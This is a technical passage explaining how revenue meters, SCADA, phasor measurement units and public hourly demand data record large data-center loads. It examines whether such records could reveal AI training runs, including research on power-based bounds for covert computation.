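# Revenue metering, SCADA and synchrophasor telemetry of large data-center loads

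## How a data center draws power and how the grid measures it

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Until recently, most were modest customers by power-company standards. *Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), gives a size of 500 MW to 1.5 GW per site for the data centers and other large loads that account for most of the current growth in demand. That is roughly the output of a large power station.

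Utilities and grid operators measure large data-center loads to send bills, keep lines and transformers within their limits, and find out what went wrong after a fault. The same records now interest people who work on AI governance, because training a large model makes a site's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Agreements to regulate training would need some way to check who is training, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter outside the site operator's control as one such check. Whether existing instruments could detect training depends on where they are connected, how often they give a reading, and how much of the variation in power is lost to averaging.

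### From the transmission line to the chip

Voltage is the electrical pressure between two conductors, in volts (V), and current is the flow of charge along them, in amperes (A). Their product is power. On the grid, voltage and current alternate between positive and negative, completing 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, but they are not always in step. Engineers therefore split power into two parts. Active power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which the load consumes energy. Reactive power, in megavars (MVAr), moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment with no net consumption, but it still uses some of the wires' capacity and affects the voltage. If the current lags the voltage by an angle φ, active power is VI cos φ and reactive power is VI sin φ, and a three-phase line carries the sum over its three conductors. Energy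 is active power added up over time, so 100 MW for one hour is 100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

High voltage keeps the current small. A 100 MW load on a 230,000-volt (230 kV) line draws only about 250 A in each conductor. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) calculates that a single 1 MW server rack on a conventional 48 V supply needs about 20,000 A. Between the line and the rack, the voltage falls and the current rises in stages.

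A large site connects to the transmission system, the network of high-voltage lines, through a substation. In the usual layout, as Meier and colleagues describe it, a transformer there lowers the voltage to between 11 and 15 kV, a medium-voltage network distributes power around the building, and further transformers lower the voltage to about 400 V for the server racks. Backup generators connect to the medium-voltage network. Most conventional sites also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and converters that powers the computers until the generators start. Power supplies in the racks then convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators on the circuit boards reduce the voltage to around 1 V for the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates losses of 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the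 rack supplies and 8–12% in the board regulators.

The utility hands electricity over to the customer at the delivery point, usually at or near the substation, where the billing meter measures it. The meter records a total that includes cooling, lighting and upstream losses. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues cite a PUE of about 1.56 for the industry average and 1.09 for Google's sites. A steady reading of 100 MW at the delivery point could therefore mean 64 MW of computing at an average site or 92 MW at one of Google's.

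Generation on the customer's side of the meter, called behind-the-meter generation, also makes the metered total lower than the site's actual load. If a site uses 100 MW and its own turbines supply 30 MW, the billing meter shows 70 MW. Without a separate meter on the turbines, the record at the delivery point does not show the other 30 MW.

Several companies are involved in supplying and metering a data center's power. The customer may be an AI developer, a cloud company, or a landlord who rents space to many tenants behind one meter. The utility supplies the customer and reads the billing meter. The transmission owner owns the high-voltage lines and substations, along with most of the instruments in them. In much of the United States, a regional transmission organization (RTO) runs the grid and the power market across many utilities. One company can hold two of these roles. For example,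 Dominion Energy is both a utility and a transmission owner in northern Virginia, where the RTO is PJM. Parts of the American West and Southeast have no RTO, and utilities there run the grid themselves. In much of Europe, one transmission system operator owns the lines and runs the grid.

Data centers have mostly not been subject to the mandatory reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the companies on its registry, such as transmission owners and operators. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) also addresses the owners and operators of large loads, but only with voluntary advice. In May 2026, NERC was still revising its registry criteria to account for them.

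### Why training makes the power rise and fall

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes each iteration. Each GPU runs its share of a batch of data forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The GPUs then pool these results in an operation called all-reduce, so that they all begin the next iteration with the same updated model.

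GPUs in a training cluster draw close to their maximum rated power while they compute. The draw drops while they exchange results, because their arithmetic units then have little to do. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the length of an iteration as the sum of these two phases, T = t_comp + t_comm. It explains that the whole cluster changes phase together because no GPU may go on until the slowest has finished computing, so thousands of small drops in power coincide. Such coincidences are rare in an ordinary office building, but a training cluster's communication software enforces them.

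How far the power drops is less settled, and grid engineers have no standard figure to look up. Choukse and colleagues measured production racks of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and found that power can fall close to idle. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a much shallower dip in their model, about 30% on average, with computing taking up 55–80% of each cycle. Part of the difference probably comes from the jobs themselves, since engineers try to overlap communication with computation, with varying success. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports production measurements of five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, in which communication accounted for up to 20% of the iteration in one model and up to 55% in another.

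The pace of the swings also varies with the scale of the job, from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, according to Choukse and colleagues. In their own measurements, most of the swing's energy falls between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a national-laboratory report by Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), puts iteration cycles at 0.1–1 Hz, with faster ripples inside the computing phase that can reach tens of hertz. A run that takes two seconds per iteration has an iteration frequency of 0.5 Hz.

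For example, a cluster might draw 100 MW while computing and 70 MW while communicating, and spend 70% of each iteration computing. Its power then swings by 30 MW within every iteration but averages 91 MW over each one. Batteries or filler computation can smooth out this swing before it reaches the delivery point. Power also dips for longer periods when the job pauses to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model used to restart after a failure.

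Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, also has phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), using a short burst of high power, and then generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode) at lower power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) measured GPU power and found that during steady serving it swings repeatedly between these two levels without returning to idle. In the same measurements, power during fine-tuning, a smaller form of training, follows a pattern that repeats with each model update and drops sharply at checkpoints.

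Inference has no regular rhythm shared across servers. Requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the timing keeps changing, and Kimpson and colleagues therefore model inference power as broadband noise. Different servers also answer different users. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the facility's demand depends on how many of its GPUs happen to be in the same phase (prefill, decode or idle) at once. If M servers vary independently, their combined variation grows only with the square root of M. Ten thousand servers that each vary by 1 kW add up to about 100 kW of variation when they are independent and 10 MW when they move in step. Over hours, inference power follows user activity, with daily and weekly patterns that a training run does not have.

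The same averaging smooths the load of ordinary cloud computing, because web hosting, databases and search consist of many unrelated tasks. Meier and colleagues list the load of traditional data centers as stable, AI inference as moderately variable and AI training as highly variable. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not produce the repeated facility-scale patterns of training. However, a regular oscillation does not prove that a data center is training AI, because badly tuned power converters can make a conventional data center oscillate too, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out.

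### Sampling, averaging and accuracy

A meter described as "good" or "precise" may be so in its sampling rate, its averaging window or its accuracy. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second, the averaging window is the period each reading averages over, and accuracy is how close a reading is to the true value of the quantity it represents. A billing meter can measure the energy used in a 15-minute interval almost perfectly without showing how power varied from second to second. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports the magnitude and angle of voltage and current many times a second, but it may be less accurate than the billing meter. The international standard for PMUs allows a 3% error in tests with an oscillating signal, which is 6.9 kV on a 230 kV voltage.

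Readings taken f_s times a second can represent variations only up to f_s/2, the Nyquist limit, so 30 readings a second can represent variations up to 15 Hz. Many instruments sample much faster internally than they report. A PMU takes thousands of samples a second but reports only 30 to 120 results a second, and the Nyquist limit of the recorded data depends on this slower reporting rate.

A faster variation does not simply disappear. It can turn up at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing:

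f_alias = |f_true − n·f_s|

where n is the whole number that brings the result below the Nyquist limit. A 23 Hz swing in readings taken 30 times a second appears at |23 − 30| = 7 Hz. In October 2024 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, met almost exactly this case at a cryptocurrency mine. The rule works the same way at the pace of AI training: a 0.9 Hz cycle read once every four seconds (0.25 times a second) appears at |0.9 − 4 × 0.25| = 0.1 Hz, a slow wave of ten seconds that does not exist. The false reading is hard to undo, since the record does not contain n. Even just below the limit the picture suffers. The trade journal PAC World describes an oscillation near 15 Hz that PMUs recorded at 30 readings a second, where the voltage seemed to swell and fade in a beat that came only from the undersampling.

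Averaging does something else: it shrinks the variation. When a meter averages a smooth swing of frequency f over a window of τ seconds, part of each rise cancels part of each fall, and the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over a half-second window leaves 64% of a 1 Hz swing, while a one-second window removes it entirely because the window holds exactly one full cycle. For long windows, the remaining fraction is at most 1/(πfτ). If the 30 MW swing in the example above occurs at 0.9 Hz, averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most about 12 kW of it on a reading of 91 MW. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A training run looks like a very steady load when averaged over intervals that long.

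Averaging before sampling prevents false slow waves in a record by removing the fast swing altogether. An instrument that takes near-instantaneous readings every few seconds retains a trace of the swing, but at the wrong frequency. This second record is more likely to mislead someone who does not know how the instrument works.

### The instruments compared

Most of the grid's data about a data center comes in five kinds of record. The slowest is public hourly data, which normally describes a whole region. One exception outside the United States is the half-hourly data that UK Power Networks, a British distribution company, publishes for a single data center, which Song and colleagues use. Those figures are on a relative scale, not in megawatts. The interval revenue meter is at the delivery point. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings substation readings to a control room,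 usually updating every one to five seconds, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. PMUs (phasor measurement units) are far faster. Point-on-wave recorders store the voltage and current waveforms, which fills storage so quickly that most record only when a disturbance triggers them. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a US Department of Energy article, names data volume as their main drawback.

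The last column of the table gives the Nyquist limit for each reporting rate, which is the upper bound on the swing frequencies that rate can capture. Filters inside a PMU weaken fast swings at frequencies well below that limit.

| Instrument | Time resolution | What it records | Fastest variation it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hourly data | 1 hour | Average demand, usually of a whole region | A cycle of 2 hours |
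| Interval revenue meter | 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Energy through the delivery point in each interval | A cycle of 10 minutes (5-minute intervals) to 2 hours (60-minute intervals) |
| SCADA | 1–5 seconds | Active and reactive power, voltage, current and switch positions at the substation | A cycle of 2–10 seconds (0.5–0.1 Hz) |
| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Size and angle of voltage and current, and grid frequency | 15, 30 or 60 Hz; the standard guarantees accuracy only up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the class of PMU |
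| Point-on-wave recorder | Often thousands of samples a second | The voltage and current waveforms | Half the sampling rate, for example 5,000 Hz at 10,000 samples a second |

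## Interval revenue meters and what billing data show

Almost every large data center has an interval revenue meter, because the utility needs one to bill the site. The meter runs from the first day of service and measures energy to within about 1%. Its readings are too far apart to show the short, repeated power swings of a training run, so billing data are more useful for finding a site's total energy use and estimating how much computation that energy could have supported.

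### From the line to the bill

A meter cannot connect directly to a 230 kV line, so instrument transformers supply it with small, proportional copies of the line's current and voltage. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) sets the rules for meters that the Texas grid operator reads itself. Under these rules, a current transformer gives 5 A when the line carries its rated current, and a voltage transformer typically gives 115 or 69 V. For example, a site that draws 150 MW at 230 kV takes about 377 A in each conductor. With current transformers rated 600 A to 5 A, the meter receives about 3.1 A at 115 V on each of three phases, or 1.1 kW in total. The meter multiplies this by about 139,000 to get 150 MW.

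Each part of this chain adds some error, and its accuracy class states how much. As PJM (2015) explains, a class 0.2 meter should read within 0.2% of the true value at full load, and a class 0.3 current transformer should be accurate to within 0.3%. ERCOT requires class 0.2 for the meter and 0.3 for the transformers, with 0.15 as an option. PJM's *Manual 01* (2025) gives a rule for combining such errors:

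total error = √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47%

On a 150 MW load, that is about 0.7 MW. PJM's limit for a primary billing system is looser, at 1%. Long wires between the transformers and the meter would add error, so PG&E's *Transmission Interconnection Handbook* (2025) limits the distance to 100 feet.

A register in the meter keeps a running total of energy, and a separate memory stores the energy used in each interval. PJM lists 15, 30 and 60 minutes as common interval lengths, while ERCOT uses 15. Britain settles its market on half-hour intervals and Australia on five-minute intervals. ERCOT's meters must hold at least 45 days of readings before they overwrite the oldest.

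A central computer then collects the readings remotely. ERCOT's *Protocols* (2010) list the meters that ERCOT reads itself, mainly at power plants and other places where power can flow into the grid. The list includes sites with generators that deliver 10 MW or more to the grid. It does not cover a data center that only consumes power, so the data center's utility normally reads the meter.

The utility or grid operator validates interval readings before billing. It can compare the sum of the intervals with the change in the register, or the main meter with a backup. It estimates readings that are missing or wrong. In one ERCOT example, a current transformer fails and the meter measures only two of three balanced phases. The meter records two-thirds of the energy, so ERCOT multiplies the reading by 1.5. If lightning destroys both the main and the backup meter, ERCOT can use SCADA data instead.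 For example, if SCADA showed 30 MWh in an earlier period when the billing meter showed 26 MWh, ERCOT would multiply a later SCADA total of 35 MWh by 26/30 to get 30.3 MWh. Anyone who studies a billing record therefore needs to know which intervals are estimates.

A billed figure can also include energy that never passed through the meter. If the meter is away from the delivery point, its software adds or subtracts the losses in between. In ERCOT's worked example, losses in a transformer, 7.4 miles of line and a reactor total about 2% of the meter's nominal load.

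In the last step, settlement, the grid operator uses the readings to divide the cost of wholesale energy among the companies that supply customers. The utility or retailer then bills the data center. If a test later finds an error above 1%, PJM adjusts the accounts, normally for no more than two months.

ERCOT's standard revenue-meter set-up for a load has one channel for active energy and two for reactive energy, one in each direction. Revenue meters usually also record peak demand, because many tariffs charge for it. Peak demand is the highest average power over any one interval, so it can be well below the highest power the site ever drew. The cluster described earlier, which alternates between 100 MW and 70 MW within each iteration, would have a peak demand of 91 MW.

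An event log records power losses, clock changes, reprogramming and periods of low voltage on any phase. Some high-end meters can also record harmonics and short waveform segments, but a utility does not need these for billing and may not collect them. Utilities can add channels for other quantities. ERCOT requires every extra channel it retrieves to use the same interval length as the settlement data, so these channels do not show the load in finer time detail.

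### What a load profile shows

Interval readings in time order form a load profile. A reading of 37.5 MWh in 15 minutes means an average of 150 MW.

A new site's load profile starts near zero at energization, when the utility first connects the supply, and rises in steps as the owner opens more data halls. A step can also come from testing, because builders often check the power and cooling systems before the servers arrive. They use load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw the planned power for hours or days. A plateau that lasts for months is better evidence that computers are running.

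The profile also gives the site's utilization. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) defines this as the average fraction of the facility's total electrical capacity that it draws over a year. A 200 MW site that averages 150 MW has a utilization of 75%. Utilization does not show how busy the chips are, because a half-empty building has low utilization even if all its chips run constantly, and chips waiting for data still draw some power.

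Long outages appear as a run of zeros, but short ones are ambiguous. If a 150 MW site disconnects for five minutes, its 15-minute reading falls to 25 MWh, the same as if it had run at 100 MW throughout. The event log can help if the supply failed. In a load transfer, the site moves to its own backup supply while the line stays live, so the log may show no loss of power.

Some interruptions to a training job last long enough to show up in interval data. If a job crashes and the site draws 80 MW less for the six minutes it takes to restart, the average for the 15-minute interval containing the interruption falls by 32 MW. Sudden dips in an otherwise flat profile are therefore consistent with training, but also with maintenance and equipment faults.

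The swings within each iteration have almost no effect on interval readings. By the averaging formula given earlier, a smooth 50 MW swing at 1 Hz shrinks to at most about 18 kW in a 15-minute average, or 4.4 kWh. ERCOT requires meters to be able to store at least 4,000 counts per interval. At 150 MW, a meter that only just meets this requirement would need counts of about 9.4 kWh each, so the remaining swing is less than one count. A few cooling fans switching on could change the reading more. The training detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed needs an averaging window of half a second or less, which is at least 1,800 times shorter than a 15-minute interval.

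### From energy to a ceiling on computation

A site that draws a steady 150 MW for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, uses 324,000 MWh. To convert this into a ceiling on training computation, an analyst needs to know how much energy an accelerator uses in an hour and how many operations it can do in that time. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training.

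*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives energy figures for Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models trained on NVIDIA H100s. The main training of the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.12 million H100-hours and an estimated 1.51 million kWh at the data center, or 1.35 kWh per H100-hour. The estimate is the chips' energy multiplied by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and by a PUE of 1.2 to include the building. At that rate, 324,000 MWh is enough for 240 million H100-hours.

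The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest design, so the table repeats the calculation for the accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack. This calculation uses an assumed draw of 120 kW for the rack's 72 accelerators and the same PUE of 1.2. The peak rates are NVIDIA's ratings for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

| | H100 | GB200 NVL72, per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Site power per accelerator | 1.35 kW | 2.0 kW |
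| Accelerators that 150 MW can supply | 111,000 | 75,000 |
| Peak rate, FLOP per second | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ceiling over 90 days, at peak rate | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Total at 40% of peak rate | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The ceiling assumes that every accelerator works at its peak rate for the full 90 days on a single training run. Real runs fall well short of this, and the last row shows a more realistic 40%. The calculation also assumes that the site has no behind-the-meter generation and that nothing else in the building uses a significant share of the power.

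The ceiling depends more on the assumed number format than on the assumed PUE. A PUE of 1.09, like Google's, would raise the ceiling by 10%, and the industry average of 1.56 would lower it by 23%. The GB200's rated speed doubles with 8-bit numbers and doubles again with 4-bit numbers, so assuming 4-bit numbers would raise the ceiling to 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* reports that the company's 4-bit format delivers more throughput per watt than an 8-bit one at equivalent accuracy.

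An energy figure can also leave out part of the site. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, assumes 560 W for each GH200 module, which combines a processor and an accelerator. That is close to the roughly 650 W per chip that the Olmo figures imply before overheads. But dividing the site's 324,000 MWh by 560 W would give 579 million accelerator-hours, 2.4 times the estimate above, because 560 W excludes cooling and the rest of the servers. By the same method, the original Apertus pretraining used about 5,000 MWh, so the site's total equals about 65 such runs.

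The ceiling is most useful for ruling sites out. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With GB200 racks at their 16-bit peak rate, a run of that size needs at least 22,000 MWh, or about 10 MW for 90 days. A site that used much less could not have done the whole run alone, unless it had more efficient chips, a lower-precision format or power that the meter missed. Using 4-bit arithmetic throughout would lower the minimum to about 2.6 MW over the same period. Consumption above the minimum shows only that a site had enough energy for the run, since it may have used that energy for something else.

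### Why high energy use does not prove training

Inference runs on the same accelerators as training and can use as much energy. NVIDIA notes that most sites have a fixed power limit and each watt can go to overhead, data processing, training or serving customers. An operator with expensive chips has good reason to stay close to that limit whatever the workload. At a steady 150 MW, a revenue meter records the same 37.5 MWh every 15 minutes whether the site is running training or inference.

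A daily cycle in load that follows user activity can indicate inference, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of training, because inference jobs that process large document collections or generate data can run day and night.

Training can also include a lot of inference. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that this made the later training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model use 17 times as much energy as that of the ordinary instruction-following version. The reasoning model's later training also used about 1.02 kWh per H100-hour, compared with 1.35 kWh in the main training. The same billed energy could therefore cover about a third more accelerator-hours of this later training than of the main training.

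Even when an inspector knows what a site claims to be running, total energy limits hidden computation only weakly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, consider an operator who declares one job and secretly runs another on the same machine. The inspector has a perfect power meter and has already confirmed that the declared job ran. They model power as

P = rF + P₀

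where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead. The meter shows only P. An operator can run the declared job in a way that uses little energy per operation, while the inspector has to allow for the possibility that it used more. The difference leaves room for hidden work.

They calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format:

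β = min[ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov C_max), (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity C_max that the declared job uses. The declared job's energy per operation can range from r_lo to r_hi, and each hidden operation uses at least r_cov of energy. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and γ is how many times faster the machine runs in the hidden job's number format. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by free machine time.

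To get these numbers, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for all-zero 8-bit integers to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers. The number format caused most of this variation, but the data values alone changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

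With a declared 16-bit job and hidden 8-bit work, the worst case is β = 1.16, when the declared job uses 42% of the machine. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations have twice the rated speed of 16-bit operations, so the remaining 58% of the time is worth 116% of the 16-bit capacity. This upper bound assumes that every quantity takes its best value for the operator at once, which may not be possible in practice. In a direct test, a cheating run used the same energy as an honest run while hiding work equal to 41% of capacity.

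An inspector with more information can lower the bound of 1.16. If the hidden job must use 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the bound falls to 0.66. Re-running the declared job on trusted hardware lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for this is ready for use. If the hidden work must also resemble the measured layers of real language models, the bound falls to 0.071. The 1.16 figure probably overstates what a secret developer could gain, because the lowest-energy operations in the main estimate multiplied zeros, which is useless for training a model.

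These results come from one type of chip and the energy counter built into it. Kimpson and colleagues do not calculate a bound for a whole facility, where cooling and power conversion would add more uncertainty. A more accurate billing meter would not solve the problem, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. The utility also has less information than the inspector, because a bill does not include a declaration of what the computers did.

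### Several meters, or several tenants

A large campus may have several delivery points, each with its own meter and perhaps its own customer account. Its total energy is the sum of all the readings. To find its peak demand, an analyst has to add the readings for each interval and take the highest total, because the separate peaks may not coincide. If one building peaks at 90 MW in the afternoon and another at 80 MW at night, the campus never reaches 170 MW.

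Calculating a campus's total load from billing data requires a list of which meters belong to the campus. Three 50 MW accounts in the names of different companies may look like three medium-sized customers when they are one 150 MW site. Grid operators have begun to write rules for the combined load. According to theCUBE Research, a proposal PJM made to the federal energy regulator in August 2026 covers new loads with a cumulative peak of at least 50 MW at a single site.

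Separate meters can also suggest that one training job spans several buildings, which a single meter would hide. If a job spans three buildings, its starts, crashes and restarts should change all three readings in the same interval. A grid fault could do this too, so the analyst would need to check the event logs. The meter clocks also have to agree. ERCOT allows an unsynchronized meter clock to drift by up to two minutes a week, which is enough to put 13% of a 15-minute interval in the wrong reading.

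The opposite problem arises when a landlord rents space to several tenants behind one meter. The utility sees only their combined load, so it cannot tell whose equipment caused a 40 MW step. The building's ceiling on computation also applies to each tenant, but it may be far too high for any one of them. In the H100 example, a tenant with a third of the power could do at most 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, compared with 8.5 × 10²⁶ for the building. To establish that share, an investigator would need the landlord's submeters, which many landlords install to divide the bill, or the power limits in the leases.

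## Looking for training runs in public hourly demand data

Anyone can download hourly electricity demand data for the contiguous United States. Hourly averages remove the power swings within each training iteration, but a long run might still raise demand when it starts and lower it when it ends. To infer a run from such a change in demand, an analyst must assume that the run changes the data center's load, that this change is large compared with the unexplained variation in regional demand, that an independent source gives the run's dates, and that nothing else changed demand at the same time.

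### The public series

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, collects hourly data on demand, generation and power flows through Form EIA-930. The data come from 63 balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal within their areas. Some are RTOs that cover many states, such as PJM, and others are single utilities, such as Seattle City Light.

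Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the data, explains that each authority calculates demand by subtracting the net flow of power to its neighbors from the metered output of its generators. The demand figure is therefore not a sum of customers' meters, and it includes any errors in the generator and power-flow meters. It also leaves out demand that on-site generators serve directly, according to EIA (2020), so a data center that runs on its own turbines may not appear at all.

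The instructions in EIA (2022) require each authority to report total demand within 60 minutes of the end of each hour. Its first figures may be estimates, which it should correct within three days or as soon as it has the actual data. If it later finds an error above 10 MWh in any hour, it has 30 days to resubmit. Some larger authorities also report demand by subregion, which EIA publishes one to two days later. The totals go back to July 2015 and the subregional figures to July 2018.

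Some steps in these data occur because several small balancing authorities have merged into larger ones, and each merger moves load from one series to another. EIA and Catalyst Cooperative also replace missing or implausible values with estimates, which could hide a real change. Catalyst Cooperative's *out eia930 hourly operations* table keeps the reported and estimated figures in separate columns, so an analyst can compare them.

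RTOs publish loads for smaller zones too. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses hourly data for eight New England zones, five of which are whole states and three of which are parts of Massachusetts. PJM's zones mostly follow the territories of its transmission owners, so Dominion's zone covers northern Virginia and much of the rest of the state. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators, publishes hourly load and day-ahead forecasts, usually for whole countries.

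EIA does not divide hourly demand by type of customer. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot surveys of data-center energy use. It identified 196 companies for the surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–DC region (EIA, 2026). In a 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office asked the agency to make annual reporting mandatory for large loads and to include their hourly consumption.

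### Whether a run changes the site's load

A training run on a new cluster can add its full load to the grid, but one on an existing cluster often replaces other work. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) describes cloud data centers as nearly fixed loads, because operators try to keep expensive equipment busy. It also says that idle server power accounts for 60% of energy use in commercial clouds, so even a drop in activity may not lower the load much.

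Demand from AI clusters can fall further, since their accelerators draw much less power when idle than when computing. How the drop appears in hourly data depends on how long they stay idle. If a 200 MW site finishes one run at noon and starts another at 3 p.m., demand dips for three hours and then returns to its earlier level. If the operator uses the gap to serve customers, there may be no dip.

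The largest step at a site may therefore come when the owner opens a new data hall, possibly weeks before the first long run.

### A 200 MW step against the forecast error

To look for a step, an analyst first estimates the demand that weather, time of day, day of the week and long-term growth would produce, and subtracts it from the actual figure. The remainder is the forecast error, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the noise. If a step of size ΔP lasts n hours, its size relative to the noise in the average over those hours is

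z = (ΔP/σ) × n^(1−H)

Here H, the Hurst exponent, describes how strongly errors persist. If each hour's error is independent of the others, H is 0.5 and z grows with the square root of n. If a high error today makes a high error tomorrow more likely, H is larger and averaging helps less.

Maine, one of the New England zones, has an average load of a little over 1,000 MW, similar to that of a small balancing authority. *Efficient and Robust Equilibrium Strategies of Utilities in Day-ahead Market* (2019) forecast demand there with a neural network, and the errors had a standard deviation of 38.7 MWh. For Germany and Luxembourg, a much larger area, *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) reports a mean absolute error of 1,776 MWh, or 3.14% of average load, in grid operators' day-ahead forecasts from 2016 to 2019. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard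 deviation is about 2,230 MWh.

| | Maine | Germany and Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | A little over 1,000 MW | 56,600 MW |
| Standard deviation of the hourly error | 38.7 MW | About 2,230 MW |
| 200 MW step, in standard deviations | 5.2 | 0.09 |

In Maine, the step in demand would stand out within about an hour. In Germany, it would not be visible in any single hour, and even a 1,000 MW step would be less than half a standard deviation.

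If the errors in the German data were independent, averaging would bring the 200 MW step to two standard deviations after about 21 days. If they were persistent, with a Hurst exponent (H) of 0.8 as an illustrative value, it would take more than 600 years. The German errors do persist, in that they follow a weekly pattern and average 944 MWh at 6 a.m., almost five times the size of the step.

An analyst studying past demand knows the actual weather, which should reduce the error. But PJM's average load is around 90,000 MW, so even a 1% error would be 900 MW, more than four times the step.

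Persistent errors can also look like steps. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, proves that a common statistical criterion for counting level shifts will almost certainly find false ones in a long enough record if it ignores persistence. The paper's detector allows for persistence and limits false alarms to an average of at most one every A days, but its detection delay grows in proportion to (log A)^(1/(1−2d)), where d measures how persistent the errors are. The exponent is 2.5 when d is 0.3, compared with 1 when d is 0.

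Changes much larger than a single 200 MW training run do show up in regional totals. EIA reports that when schools and businesses closed in March 2020, PJM's evening peak was about 5% lower than expected, a change of several thousand megawatts.

A utility can detect training runs more easily than the public can because it can examine its substations separately. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) divides one utility's forecast error among its buses, the points where load connects to the transmission system, and finds that a few of them drive the largest errors. If one of those buses supplied a data center, the utility could see a change in the data center's demand there, but in the public total an opposite error elsewhere could cancel it.

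### Two studies of power plants near AI data centers

Two studies look for the effects of AI models in hourly grid records. *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training* (Choi, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, examines two Google sites. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026), from Stony Brook University, covers many sites and model releases. Their designs differ, but both use the Environmental Protection Agency's hourly records of fossil-fuel power plants to test whether plants near AI data centers produced more around the time of training. Neither study uses regional demand as its outcome or identifies an individual training run from the grid data.

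#### Google's sites in Oklahoma and Iowa

Google does not publish hourly power data for its sites, so Choi infers when and where it trained its models. Google trained PaLM, a large language model, on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 accelerators. In May 2022 it announced a cluster of about 9,000 of these chips in Mayes County, Oklahoma. The thesis therefore places the training of PaLM and an earlier model, GLaM, at that site between November 2021 and February 2022. It uses press reports and company statements to place part of Gemini 1.0's training at Council Bluffs, Iowa, between May and August 2023. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), an RTO, covers the Oklahoma site, and another RTO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), covers the Iowa site.

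Choi then looks for the plants most likely to respond to each site. Electricity prices differ from place to place when transmission lines are full, so plants whose prices move together are probably on the same side of the bottlenecks. By this measure, two coal plants were close to the Oklahoma site and three to the Iowa site. The comparison groups are 17 and 13 electrically distant coal plants. A method called synthetic difference-in-differences weights the distant plants so that their combined trend matches that of the nearby plants before training. The effect in a given month is

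(nearby − weighted distant in that month) − (average of the same gap before training)

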